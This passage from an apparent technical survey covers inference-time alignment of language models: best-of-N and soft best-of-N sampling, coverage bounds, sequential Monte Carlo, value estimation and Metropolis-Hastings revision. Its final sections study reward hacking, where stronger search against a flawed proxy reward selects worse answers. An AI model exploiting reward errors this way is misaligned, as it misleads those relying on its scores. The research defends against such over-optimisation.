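| 4 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.84 | 2.57 |
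| 64 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 | 2.96 |

Best-of-4 gains 0.96 over the base model, or 1.70 per nat, while a tilted distribution at the same distance gains 1.85 per nat. By N = 64 the difference has disappeared, because both methods put nearly all their probability on C and D.

Best-of-N isn't always this close to the tilted distribution. It multiplies the probability of a text whose reward is at percentile u by about N · u^(N−1), which is the same as tilting with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this ratio to show that the two distributions coincide exactly only when the reward increases linearly with the logarithm of its own percentile.

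An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) breaks that condition. Three outputs have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle output is only slightly better than the worst, but best-of-N makes it much more likely because it uses only the outputs' ranks. Best-of-4 gets an average reward of 0.24, compared with 0.32 for a tilted distribution at the same distance from the base model. Beirami and colleagues tested another three-output example and found best-of-N very close to optimal, but they measured success by win rate, which also depends only on rank. Best-of-N is therefore an efficient way to raise the win rate against the base model, but it is less reliable for raising the average reward when rewards are unevenly spaced.

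Sampling also takes computation, which is separate from the distance from the base model. A program can keep drawing until the reward reaches a threshold, which yields the filtered distribution. With a threshold of 2 in the toy case, this takes five draws on average and gives an average reward of 2.25, at 1.61 nats from the base model. Best-of-5 also takes five draws and gives 1.87 at 0.74 nats. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution at β = 1 takes slightly more draws and gives 1.76 at 0.53 nats. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that best-of-N gets more reward per nat, while the threshold gets more reward from a given amount of computation. With a trustworthy checker, distance from the base model matters little, so the threshold is the better choice.

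### Softening the choice

In ordinary best-of-N, N controls both the amount of computation and how strong the selection is. Soft best-of-N separates them by adding a parameter β. It draws N texts and picks one at random, giving text i a probability proportional to exp(r(xᵢ)/β). As β approaches 0, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and when β is very large, it amounts to a single draw from the base model. At any fixed β, the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

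*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the sampler's output with N draws is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows exponentially, so a small β can require many more draws. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes 28 draws at β = 1 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. Fewer draws may be enough in a particular case, but the 1/N rate can't be improved in general.

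Stopping at a small N is at least cautious, because soft best-of-N is never further from the base model than the tilted distribution it approximates, as Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They also show how to bound the sampler's distance from above using only samples. For each batch of N texts, they subtract the entropy of the selection probabilities from log N, then average the results over many batches. This average exceeds the tilted distribution's distance by less than log 2. An earlier bound, in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), uses only N and the range of the reward. For the toy case at β = 1, it approaches 3 nats as N grows, while the true distance approaches 0.53.

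A small change to the selection rule gives much faster convergence. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) adds independent noise from an exponential distribution with mean 1 to each r(xᵢ)/β and returns the text with the highest total. The output is drawn exactly from the tilted distribution with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N, where a is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, and from some other distribution otherwise. In the toy case at β = 1, a is 17%, so this probability is 53% at N = 4 and 95% at N = 16. On the uneven three-output example with β = 0.5 and N = 10, the divergence from the target was 0.0004, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-N.

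This rule gives the benefit of rejection sampling on a fixed budget and doesn't require knowing r_max. But it still depends on a. If rejection sampling accepts one text in a million, a thousand draws give an exact part of only 0.1%.

### Coverage and the number of queries

Huang, Block and colleagues study what any sampling algorithm could achieve. In their sample-and-evaluate framework, a program draws complete texts from the base model and receives the probability and reward of each one. The framework measures efficiency by the total number of draws, ignoring text length and parallel hardware. The program can't intervene in a half-written text, so the framework's limits don't apply to methods that do.

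They measure the base model against a comparator, a better distribution q that the program hopes to match. The coverage coefficient compares the two:

- average coverage is the mean of q(x)/p(x) over texts drawn from q;
- worst-case coverage is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) for any text.

A larger coefficient means the base model covers the comparator less well. When the comparator is a tilted distribution, the worst-case coverage coefficient equals the expected number of samples rejection sampling needs to produce one accepted output.

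| Comparator in the toy case | exp(KL) | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 15.1 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Filtered, reward of 2 or more | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always D | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each number is at least as large as the one to its left. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the average is at least exp(KL) and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A few texts that the base model almost never writes can make the average huge while barely affecting the KL divergence. For a filtered distribution, all three numbers equal 1/A, where A is the base model's success rate, so the distinctions matter little for problems with a sound 0/1 checker.

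The number of samples needed depends on coverage because a program in this model can only choose among the texts it has drawn. If the comparator gets its reward from texts that the base model writes once in a thousand attempts, a hundred draws will usually contain none of them, and no selection rule can make up for that. Huang, Block and colleagues show that, with an accurate reward, best-of-N's shortfall from the comparator shrinks roughly as average coverage divided by N, and exponentially once N exceeds worst-case coverage. Their bounds also include a term for errors in the reward, and these errors can make a large N harmful.

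The lower bound applies to every algorithm in the computational model. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model. For any budget N up to about 1/ε, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and a small average coverage coefficient where every algorithm falls short of the comparator by at least about 1/N. On such a problem, cutting the shortfall from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many draws. This is a worst case, and an ordinary prompt may be much easier.

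*The Coverage Principle* (2025) replaces the average with a less fragile measure, the share of the comparator's outputs that are at least M times less likely under the base model than under the comparator. With a few times M samples, best-of-N loses little more than that share of the reward. The paper also proves that when this share is large, best-of-N does badly on some 0/1 reward.

The coefficient can be misleading when averaged over prompts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the mean of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the chance of drawing an optimal answer. It shows that best-of-N fails on at most a fraction (response coverage)/N of prompts. Suppose p is 0.5 for nine prompts in ten and 0.001 for the rest. Response coverage is then about 102, almost entirely because of the hard prompts. With 1,000 draws,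 the bound on the failure rate is 10%, while the true rate is 3.7%. With ten draws, nearly all the easy prompts succeed and nearly all the hard ones fail, so quoting one required number of samples for the whole set makes little sense.

### Why the cost is exponential in KL

If a share w of the base model's outputs pass the threshold, the threshold method takes 1/w draws on average to find one. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model's is log(1/w) nats, so the average number of draws is exactly exp(KL).

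Soft best-of-N chooses its output using the same weights as importance sampling, which estimates averages under a target distribution by drawing from another distribution and weighting each draw by the ratio of the two probabilities. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided that the logarithm of this ratio doesn't vary too much under the target. With far fewer draws, the estimate can fail even for a quantity that always equals 1, because the sample misses the region where the target has most of its probability.

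Reaching a target 2.3 nats away therefore takes around 10 draws, while 7 nats takes about 1,100 and 20 nats takes nearly 500 million. The same exponential relationship limits best-of-N, which can shift the output distribution by at most 5.9 nats with a thousand draws and at most 12.8 with a million.

The distance to the filtered distribution depends only on the base model's success rate, whether the solutions have 60 tokens or 600. Sampling takes few draws when the model already produces the whole desired behaviour fairly often. It takes far more when every part of a text needs a small improvement, because the divergences add up over the tokens and the number of draws grows exponentially with their sum. Lowering the temperature in the three-token example moved one next-token distribution by 0.09 nats. A change of that size at every step adds up to 9 nats over 100 tokens, which requires about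 8,000 draws, and to 54 nats over 600 tokens, which requires more than 10²³.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* examines this problem in a simplified setting where the symbols of a sequence are independent and its reward is the average of their individual rewards. Tilting each symbol separately gives the same ideal distribution as tilting the whole sequence. But choosing the best of N complete sequences becomes less efficient as they get longer, because one sequence must happen to have good symbols in many positions at once. A program that chooses symbol by symbol can keep each good symbol as it finds it.

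## Can a text be steered while it is being written?

To choose each token well, a program needs a measure of how promising the unfinished text is. An exact formula gives this measure for the tilted distribution, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### The exact rule for the next token

Let s be a partial text and v a possible next token, so that sv is the text extended by v. Adding up the tilted probabilities, p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, of all complete texts x that begin with s gives the probability that a text from the tilted distribution starts that way:

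π(s) = p(s) · V(s) / Z.

Here V(s) is the lookahead value,

V(s) = Σ p(y | s) · exp(r(sy)/β),

where the sum runs over every possible ending y. It is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's own continuations of s. Dividing π(sv) by π(s) gives the rule for the next token:

π(v | s) = p(v | s) · V(sv) / V(s).

A program that follows this rule at every step draws exactly from the tilted distribution and throws nothing away. For a complete text, V is exp(r/β), and before the first token it is Z. In between it satisfies a recursion,

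V(s) = Σ p(v | s) · V(sv),

because finishing s means choosing a next token and then finishing the longer text. The recursion also ensures that the new next-token probabilities sum to 1. If the target is a filter instead of a tilt, exp(r/β) becomes 1 or 0, and V(s) is simply the chance that the base model finishes s correctly.

Accepting or rejecting tokens during writing can take far fewer samples than filtering complete texts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares coverage for single steps with coverage for whole sequences. If the target at most doubles the probability of any next token, accepting or rejecting tokens one at a time takes about two proposals per token, or 200 for a text of 100 tokens. But the probability of the whole text may rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so rejection sampling on complete texts could need around 10³⁰ drafts.

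### A two-token example

The toy case can illustrate the rule if each answer has two tokens. Suppose that the token K begins answers A and D, while M begins B and C. The base model starts with K 55% of the time. After K it writes A ten times as often as D, and after M it writes B twice as often as C. At β = 1,

V(K) = (10/11) · 1 + (1/11) · 20.09 = 2.74,

V(M) = (2/3) · 2.72 + (1/3) · 7.39 = 4.28.

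The average of these two, weighted by the first-token probabilities, is 3.43, the same Z as before. The rule multiplies K's probability by 2.74/3.43, which lowers it from 0.55 to 0.44, and M's rises to 0.56. If K comes first, the probability of continuing to D rises from 0.09 to 0.67. The overall probability of D is 0.44 · 0.67, or 0.29, which matches the tilted distribution.

At β = 0.25 the preference reverses, and K gets a probability of 0.95. Answers that begin with M still have a much higher average reward under the base model, 1.33 against 0.27, but a low β makes the small chance of reaching D outweigh everything else.

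### Estimating the value

Nobody can sum over every ending of a realistic text, so programs estimate V. The most direct way is to let the base model finish the partial text several times and average exp(r/β) over these rollouts. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value this way, which requires no training. The estimate is unbiased but takes a lot of computation. Eight rollouts for each of ten candidate tokens, at every step of a 600-token answer, would generate about 14 million tokens, enough for 24,000 complete answers. Rollouts are also least informative on texts that the base model rarely finishes correctly, where guidance matters most. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight rollouts will nearly always contain no correct answer.

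A trained scorer replaces the rollouts with a prediction. *FUDGE* (2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have a required property, and multiplies the next-token probabilities by the classifier's output. This rule is correct for a yes-or-no property, except for errors made by the classifier.

Controlled decoding trains a scorer to predict the reward the base model will eventually earn. A program can use this prediction in the same way as reward-augmented decoding, or generate several blocks of text and keep the one with the highest score. The expected reward differs from the lookahead value, and using exp(expected reward/β) in place of that value can cause large errors. In the toy case at β = 0.25, this substitution gives K a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.95. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language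 Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also note that always picking the highest-scoring candidate does not sample from the target, even with perfect scores.

GenARM trains a second language model on human preferences between complete responses. The reward for a whole text is the sum of this model's token log-probabilities. At each step, GenARM multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by a power of the second model's, so one pass through the second model scores the entire vocabulary.

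Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, point out that scorers like these must be replaced when the reward changes. They instead train a generator on molecules labelled with their properties. To steer it, they compare its next-token probabilities under different requested properties and favour tokens that are more likely under the properties with higher rewards. One generator handled 24 reward functions without retraining, though it first needed training on about 10 billion tokens. Each requested set of properties also adds a pass through the model at every token.

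Weak-to-strong search scores partial texts with two small models, one a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty moves the small model towards its own tilted distribution. If it reaches that distribution, the tuned model's probability for a partial text s, divided by the untuned model's, equals V(s)/Z, where V is defined over the small model's continuations. The difference between their log-probabilities is then log V(s) plus a constant. The search uses the large model to extend several partial texts by a chunk of tokens at a time and keeps those with the largest difference.

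The borrowed value describes how well the small model would finish the text, but the large model may finish it quite differently. The procedure also searches for high scores, so it does not sample from the tilted distribution. In the toy case at β = 1, a search that keeps only one partial text always keeps M and never finds D, even with exact values.

| Method | What needs training | What stays frozen | Score for a partial text |
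|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Nothing | Base model | Average of exp(reward/β) over sampled endings |
| FUDGE | Classifier for partial texts | Base model | Predicted chance of the required property |
| Controlled decoding | Scorer for partial texts | Base model | Predicted reward |
| GenARM | Second language model | Base model | Sum of the second model's token log-probabilities |
| Weak-to-strong search | Small tuned model, unless one already exists | Large base model and small untuned model | Log-probability gap between the small models |

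### Cheaper rejection at every step

Scoring every token in the vocabulary is usually too slow. A program can instead propose one token or block from the base model and accept it with a probability that increases with its value. As with complete texts, this requires an upper limit on the value, and setting the limit too high causes more rejections than necessary.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a learned baseline, which predicts from the current state how high the next candidate's value is likely to be. If u is the candidate's estimated log-value and b the baseline, the sampler accepts with probability min(1, exp(u − b)). When no candidate is likely to be good, the baseline is low, so the sampler doesn't keep drawing until it finds an exceptional one. Candidates above the baseline introduce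 some error, and the user sets a parameter that limits how often they occur.

The largest reported savings are 7-fold over best-of-N and 12.5-fold over rejection sampling at each step. Madhow and colleagues measured them on a problem without text. A diffusion model, which turns noise into data step by step, generated points in a plane from a mixture of two Gaussians. The reward was 1 in a region that the base model reached about 0.1% of the time. Errors in the estimated value kept both step-by-step samplers away from the true target, but an additional round of best-of-3 brought the new method close to it.

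The savings on text were smaller. The team used LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. They asked it for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with the letters A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. The learned baselines matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries. In one setting the average reward was 0.917 for 1.59 times the computation of an unguided sample, compared with 0.893 for best-of-2. Rejection sampling at the same β reached 0.923 but took 12.6 times the computation. These figures exclude training the value estimate and the baselines.

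### Growing several texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo grows a pool of partial texts, called particles, and moves computation towards the promising ones. Each round has three steps.

1. Propose. The program extends each partial text s by a token or block v drawn from a proposal distribution q, which is often the base model itself.
2. Weight. It gives the extended text the weight

   w = [ p(v | s) / q(v | s) ] · V̂(sv) / V̂(s),

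   where V̂ is the estimated value. The first factor corrects for proposals that differ from the base model, and the second measures how much the new token improved the text's prospects.
3. Resample. It draws a new pool of the same size from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Strong partial texts may appear several times, and weak ones tend to disappear.

Suppose four particles in the toy case begin with K, K, M and M. With exact values at β = 1, each K has weight 0.80 and each M has weight 1.25. After resampling, each K has 0.78 copies on average and each M has 1.22. At the final token, the program uses the true exp(r/β) instead of an estimate, then picks one finished text with probability proportional to its final weight.

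The true reward at the end corrects for earlier mistakes. With enough particles, the output approaches the tilted distribution even if the intermediate values are poor, though poor values can require an impractical number of particles. If the program proposes from the base model and resamples only at the end, the procedure reduces to soft best-of-N.

Zhao and colleagues call the estimated value a twist, after the statistical method of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. They write exp(βr), so their β is the reciprocal of the one here. They train the twist as a separate network while the base model stays frozen. Their contrastive training raises the twist on the beginnings of texts sampled approximately from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist already favours. It heavily penalizes missing good beginnings, in the hope that errors early in a text won't eliminate beginnings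 that would have turned out well.

The twist can improve the proposals too. If q is proportional to p(v | s) · V̂(sv), the weight becomes

w = Σ p(v | s) · V̂(sv) / V̂(s),

which no longer depends on the token drawn. By the recursion, it equals 1 whenever the values are exact. Every particle then has the same weight, and the pool has no advantage over a single text.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely single texts drawn from such proposals, without resampling, followed the target. In one test, GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. The contrastive twist was 0.55 nats from the target, compared with 1.01 for FUDGE's training method and 1.04 for a model fine-tuned with Proximal Policy Optimization. In another test, a small story-writing model had to produce 15 tokens that led naturally into ten given ones. Fine-tuning a second model on exact samples from the target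 did best, at 13.3 nats, compared with 23.9 for the contrastive twist. Training a twist is therefore not always better than fine-tuning a model, particularly if exact samples are easy to obtain.

These distances are normally impossible to compute because they depend on Z. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates Z by multiplying together the average weights from each round. The mean of this estimate is exactly Z, but its logarithm is too low on average. If an exact sample from the target is available, a modified run that keeps it in the pool gives an estimate of log Z that is too high on average. The gap between the two averages bounds the sampler's distance from the target.

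### When the particles become copies

Resampling can fill the pool with copies of one text. Even if 32 particles all have equal weights, drawing 32 replacements at random leaves out about 12 of them. If this is repeated at every token, all 32 texts typically descend from a single text that was in the pool about 60 tokens earlier, so at the end of a 600-token answer they share their first 540 tokens. The program does the computation for 32 texts but explores hardly any alternatives to the opening, which may contain the decisive mistake. The pool loses its variety even sooner when the weights are unequal.

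A common precaution is to resample only when the weights become too uneven. The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, 1/Σ wᵢ², where the weights wᵢ are scaled to sum to 1. It is 4 for four equal weights and 3.8 in the example above, and it approaches 1 as one particle gains nearly all the weight. A program might resample when the effective sample size drops below half the number of particles.

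Waiting doesn't help if the proposals are poor. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this problem for language models that, like LLaDA, refine a whole text over many steps. Proposals from the base model rarely reach high-reward text, so most particles soon have negligible weights. The paper uses a nested method to address this, in which an inner sampler improves the proposals for the outer one.

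Markovic-Voronov and colleagues restore variety by rewriting some of the copies. Their program first extends the texts in the pool block by block, using only the rewards of the partial texts so far. When resampling duplicates a low-reward text, the program regenerates the last few blocks of the copy, estimates the lookahead values of the old and new versions with short rollouts, and then accepts or rejects the new version. Limiting rollouts to these copies avoids most of the computation that rollouts would require. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of HumanEval and 78.4% of MATH500.

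### Revising a complete draft

The accept-or-reject step in that program is an example of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can also work on complete texts without any lookahead value. It starts from a text x and proposes a changed text x′ with probability q(x′ | x). It accepts the change with probability

min( 1, π(x′) · q(x | x′) / [ π(x) · q(x′ | x) ] ),

and otherwise keeps x and tries again. The unknown Z cancels. The rule balances the flow between every pair of texts. If the proposals can eventually reach every text and the chain does not cycle, its long-run distribution is π.

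Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, apply this to machine translation. Their program picks a random position in the current translation, deletes everything from there on, and lets the base model write a new ending. For the tilted distribution, the base model's probabilities appear once in the target and once in the proposal, and they cancel as well. The acceptance probability becomes

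min( 1, exp( (r(x′) − r(x)) / β ) · n / n′ ),

where n and n′ are the lengths of the old and new texts. The length factor is there because a longer text has more positions at which the cut could fall. For texts of equal length, the program always accepts an improvement. It accepts a loss of one point of reward 37% of the time at β = 1 and 2% of the time at β = 0.25. It needs the reward and the ability to restart from a prefix, but no log-probabilities.

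Faria and colleagues ran their main experiments on a different target, proportional to exp(r/β) alone, so they used the base model only to make proposals. They tested two 7-billion-parameter translation models from English into German and Russian, and from each into English, with 128 steps per sentence. One automatic quality score was the reward, and they used another to grade the results. Their method gave a better combination of quality and diversity than ordinary sampling in six of the eight settings. From German to English, it raised the reward but had a lower grading score than ordinary sampling.

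The drafts must be written one after another, so a run of 128 steps took six hours, compared with one hour for 128 independent samples. It took longer even though it generated only about half as many tokens, since each step rewrites about half a translation. Part of the delay came from scoring every draft with a large quality model. The chains also tended to get stuck. Rewriting from a point near the end often reproduces the same text, and rewriting a good translation from near the beginning usually makes it worse, so the program rejects the change. In a test on one sentence, changing single words almost always lowered the reward, while new endings improved the translation about half the time.

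### How accurate the value must be

Small errors in the value can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, and a rule that forbids c. The correct sampler writes a and b equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise, the sampler writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 600 tokens it writes about 314 a's instead of 300, a shift of more than one standard deviation. The total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is then about 0.44. In general, this distance grows like the size of the error in the value times the square root of the text's length. Every text still obeys the rule, so the error affects variety and faithfulness to the target but doesn't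 matter to someone who needs a single valid text.

A late value estimate can do more damage. In a second example, the reward is the share of 1s in a string of random bits, with β set to 1 divided by the length. Under the target distribution, each bit is 1 about 73% of the time. If the estimate always arrives one step late, it contains no information about the token being chosen, and the sampler produces 1s only 50% of the time. A scorer that recognises a bad reasoning step only after the next step is written has a similar defect.

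Rohatgi and colleagues respond with a sampler that can delete tokens. At a partial text s, it gives deleting the last token a weight of V̂(s) and adding each possible next token v a weight of p(v | s) · V̂(sv). Low values for the extensions make deletion more likely, so the sampler can use late information to undo earlier choices. If the estimates are always within a constant factor of the true value, and the reward for finished texts is exact, the sampler can get as close to the target as desired, and errors no longer build up with length.

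Allowing deletion means that writing a text takes many more moves. With exact values, deletion and extension are equally likely, so the text grows by a random walk and the number of moves is roughly the square of its length, or about 360,000 for 600 tokens. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model writing test cases for Python functions, deletion made the distribution of lengths more accurate but had little effect on the share of distinct outputs.

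Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how far an estimate may violate the recursion. They define the Bellman error ε so that V̂(s) and Σ p(v | s) · V̂(sv) never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that, in the worst case, any sampler in their model needs time that grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get reasonably close to the target for a text with T steps. With an ε of 0.1, this expression is about 575 for 100 steps and 4 · 10¹⁶ for 600. If ε is around 1/T, the expression stays below 2 at any length, and sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time.

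The threshold matters more than the polynomial time bound, which is still discouraging. For sequential Monte Carlo, the bound includes the sixth power of the largest factor by which the estimated value can change in one step. If one step can change the value tenfold, that term alone is a million. Generating a single text guided by the estimated values takes much less computation, but the error after t steps is guaranteed only to be at most 2tε, which is meaningless after 100 steps unless ε is below 0.005. Applying Metropolis–Hastings corrections to complete texts drawn this way shrinks the error exponentially with the number of corrections.

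Zhu and Lu's exponential bound is compatible with the guarantee for deletion, which tolerates values that are wrong by a factor of two, because the two results rest on different assumptions about error. An error of 10% in each application of the recursion can build up to an enormous error at the start of a long text, but Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the total error stays bounded at every length. An estimate that satisfies the recursion exactly is also safe, because it is the correct value for a slightly different reward, and the sampler's error is no larger than that difference implies. Ordinary regression does not ensure that a scorer satisfies the recursion.

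Both results so far limit the worst error on any partial text. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, need only an average error for sequential Monte Carlo. With N particles and H steps, they bound the total variation distance by

√( H² · C · (D + 1) / N ),

where C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of a single step, and D measures the average error of the values. For 20 steps, perfect values and C = 2, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 80,000 particles. Some of this is slack in the bound, but not all. Even with perfect values, standard sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows with the square root of the length, although a single text guided by the same values would be enough. Adding rejection sampling to each round removes this defect.

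Golowich and colleagues tested the theory in a setting where they could compute the true value, V. The base model and the target were the same language model with different prompts, so the ratio of their probabilities gave V directly. Both C and the error in the values predicted how far the sampler was from the target.

Mathematics problems gave a different result. With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate than best-of-32 on most MATH500 problems, across 100 runs of each method per problem. But more accurate values did not go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. The theory measures how faithfully a program samples from the tilted distribution, and a program can solve more problems while sampling less faithfully.

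## What goes wrong when the reward is only a proxy?

Even a program that samples perfectly from the tilted distribution reproduces every mistake in the reward. A proxy reward may track true quality well on typical texts but badly on rare ones, which a longer search finds more often. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item most. Likewise, the top-scoring draft among many tends to have both real merit and an error in its favour. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward hacking or over-optimisation.

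Suppose that answer D in the toy case is worthless despite its reward of 3, and that the other rewards are accurate.

| N | Mean proxy reward of best-of-N | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.96 | 0.08 |

The first few extra draws mostly replace A and B with C, which is a real improvement. Later draws mostly replace C with D. The proxy reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy gets no warning.

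*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a small reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers with many steps. It ranked a wordy wrong solution to one problem first out of 1,000, and a short correct solution to another problem 976th.

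### How quality rises and falls

Human judgements are too expensive for experiments on this scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data for training the proxy, and its score counts as true quality. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

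where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that fine-tune a model on preferences without training a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as the measure of quality, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic.

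*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) gives a newer law, in which performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the base model brings no benefit. Doubling the useful KL budget would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, for both best-of-N and tilting.

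For a single prompt, expected true quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once, provided that true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That is the usual picture of a flawed reward model. Khalaf and colleagues state the result as a theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 20% of the time at N = 1, 2% at N = 10, 47% at N = 1,000 and less than 1% at N = 10,000.

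To search for the turning point, HedgeTune needs a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too slow for everyday use. In one test, the relation between proxy and true reward was deliberately reversed for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-N with a tuned β then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 draws. If a proxy always opposes the true reward, tuning doesn't help because the unmodified base model is already the best choice.

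### A bound for best-of-N

Best-of-N can return a text x only if x is among the N draws, which has probability at most N · p(x), so it can't raise any text's probability by more than a factor of N. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on texts drawn from the base model, it is at most N · ε² on texts that best-of-N selects, and the average error on those texts is at most √(N · ε²).

Huang and colleagues combine this with the benefit of drawing more candidates. Let R be the highest possible reward, and C the average coverage coefficient of the comparator, the better distribution that best-of-N hopes to match. Up to a constant factor, and once N is at least about C · log(R/ε), best-of-N falls short of the comparator's true reward by at most

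R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the risk that no draw is good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing a text because of an error in the proxy reward, and it rises with N.

The two terms are about equal when N is (R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3). For example, if we ignore constants and the logarithm and set R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first term is nearly zero, but the second is 1, the entire range of the reward.

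Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C · ε²), which is about 0.03 in the example, no matter how much computation it uses. Best-of-N cannot match this in general, because for every N there is a problem with modest coverage where its shortfall is at least about ε^(2/3). If the reward model had a tenth of the error, the best achievable guarantee would be ten times better, but best-of-N's would be only 4.6 times better.

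Best-of-N falls behind because N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the method selects for high reward, so drawing more candidates also means relying more on the reward.

The gap closes when the worst-case coverage coefficient is also small. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then comes close to the best rate, with the worst-case coefficient in place of C. The two coefficients are equal for a filtered distribution, so mathematics tests with right-or-wrong answers suit best-of-N relatively well.

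### Pessimism through a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

½ · Σ p(x) · [ q(x)/p(x) − 1 ]² = ½ · ( C(q) − 1 ),

where C(q) = Σ q(x)²/p(x) is the average coverage coefficient of the new distribution q. This penalty is directly related to the damage that reward errors can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on texts from q is at most √(C(q) · ε²). Limiting C(q) limits how much q can gain from errors. A KL limit gives no such assurance, because the coefficient can be enormous while the KL divergence is small.

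To find the best q, set the derivative of the penalised reward to zero for each text. This gives

r(x) − β · ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) = constant,

so q(x)/p(x) must be a straight-line function of the reward. Probabilities can't be negative, so the line stops at zero:

q(x) = p(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − λ) / β ).

The number λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and texts with rewards below λ get zero probability. Above λ, the multiplier grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as in the tilted distribution.

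The program estimates λ from N draws.

1. It sorts the draws by reward and begins by keeping all of them.
2. It computes λ = (S − β)/s, where s is the share of draws it has kept and S is the sum of their rewards divided by N.
3. If λ is below the lowest reward it has kept, it stops. Otherwise, it removes the draws with that reward and computes λ again.

With β = 0.25 and the exact probabilities of the toy case, this procedure removes A and B and stops at λ = 1. It multiplies the probabilities of C and D by 4 and 8, which raises them to 0.6 and 0.4.

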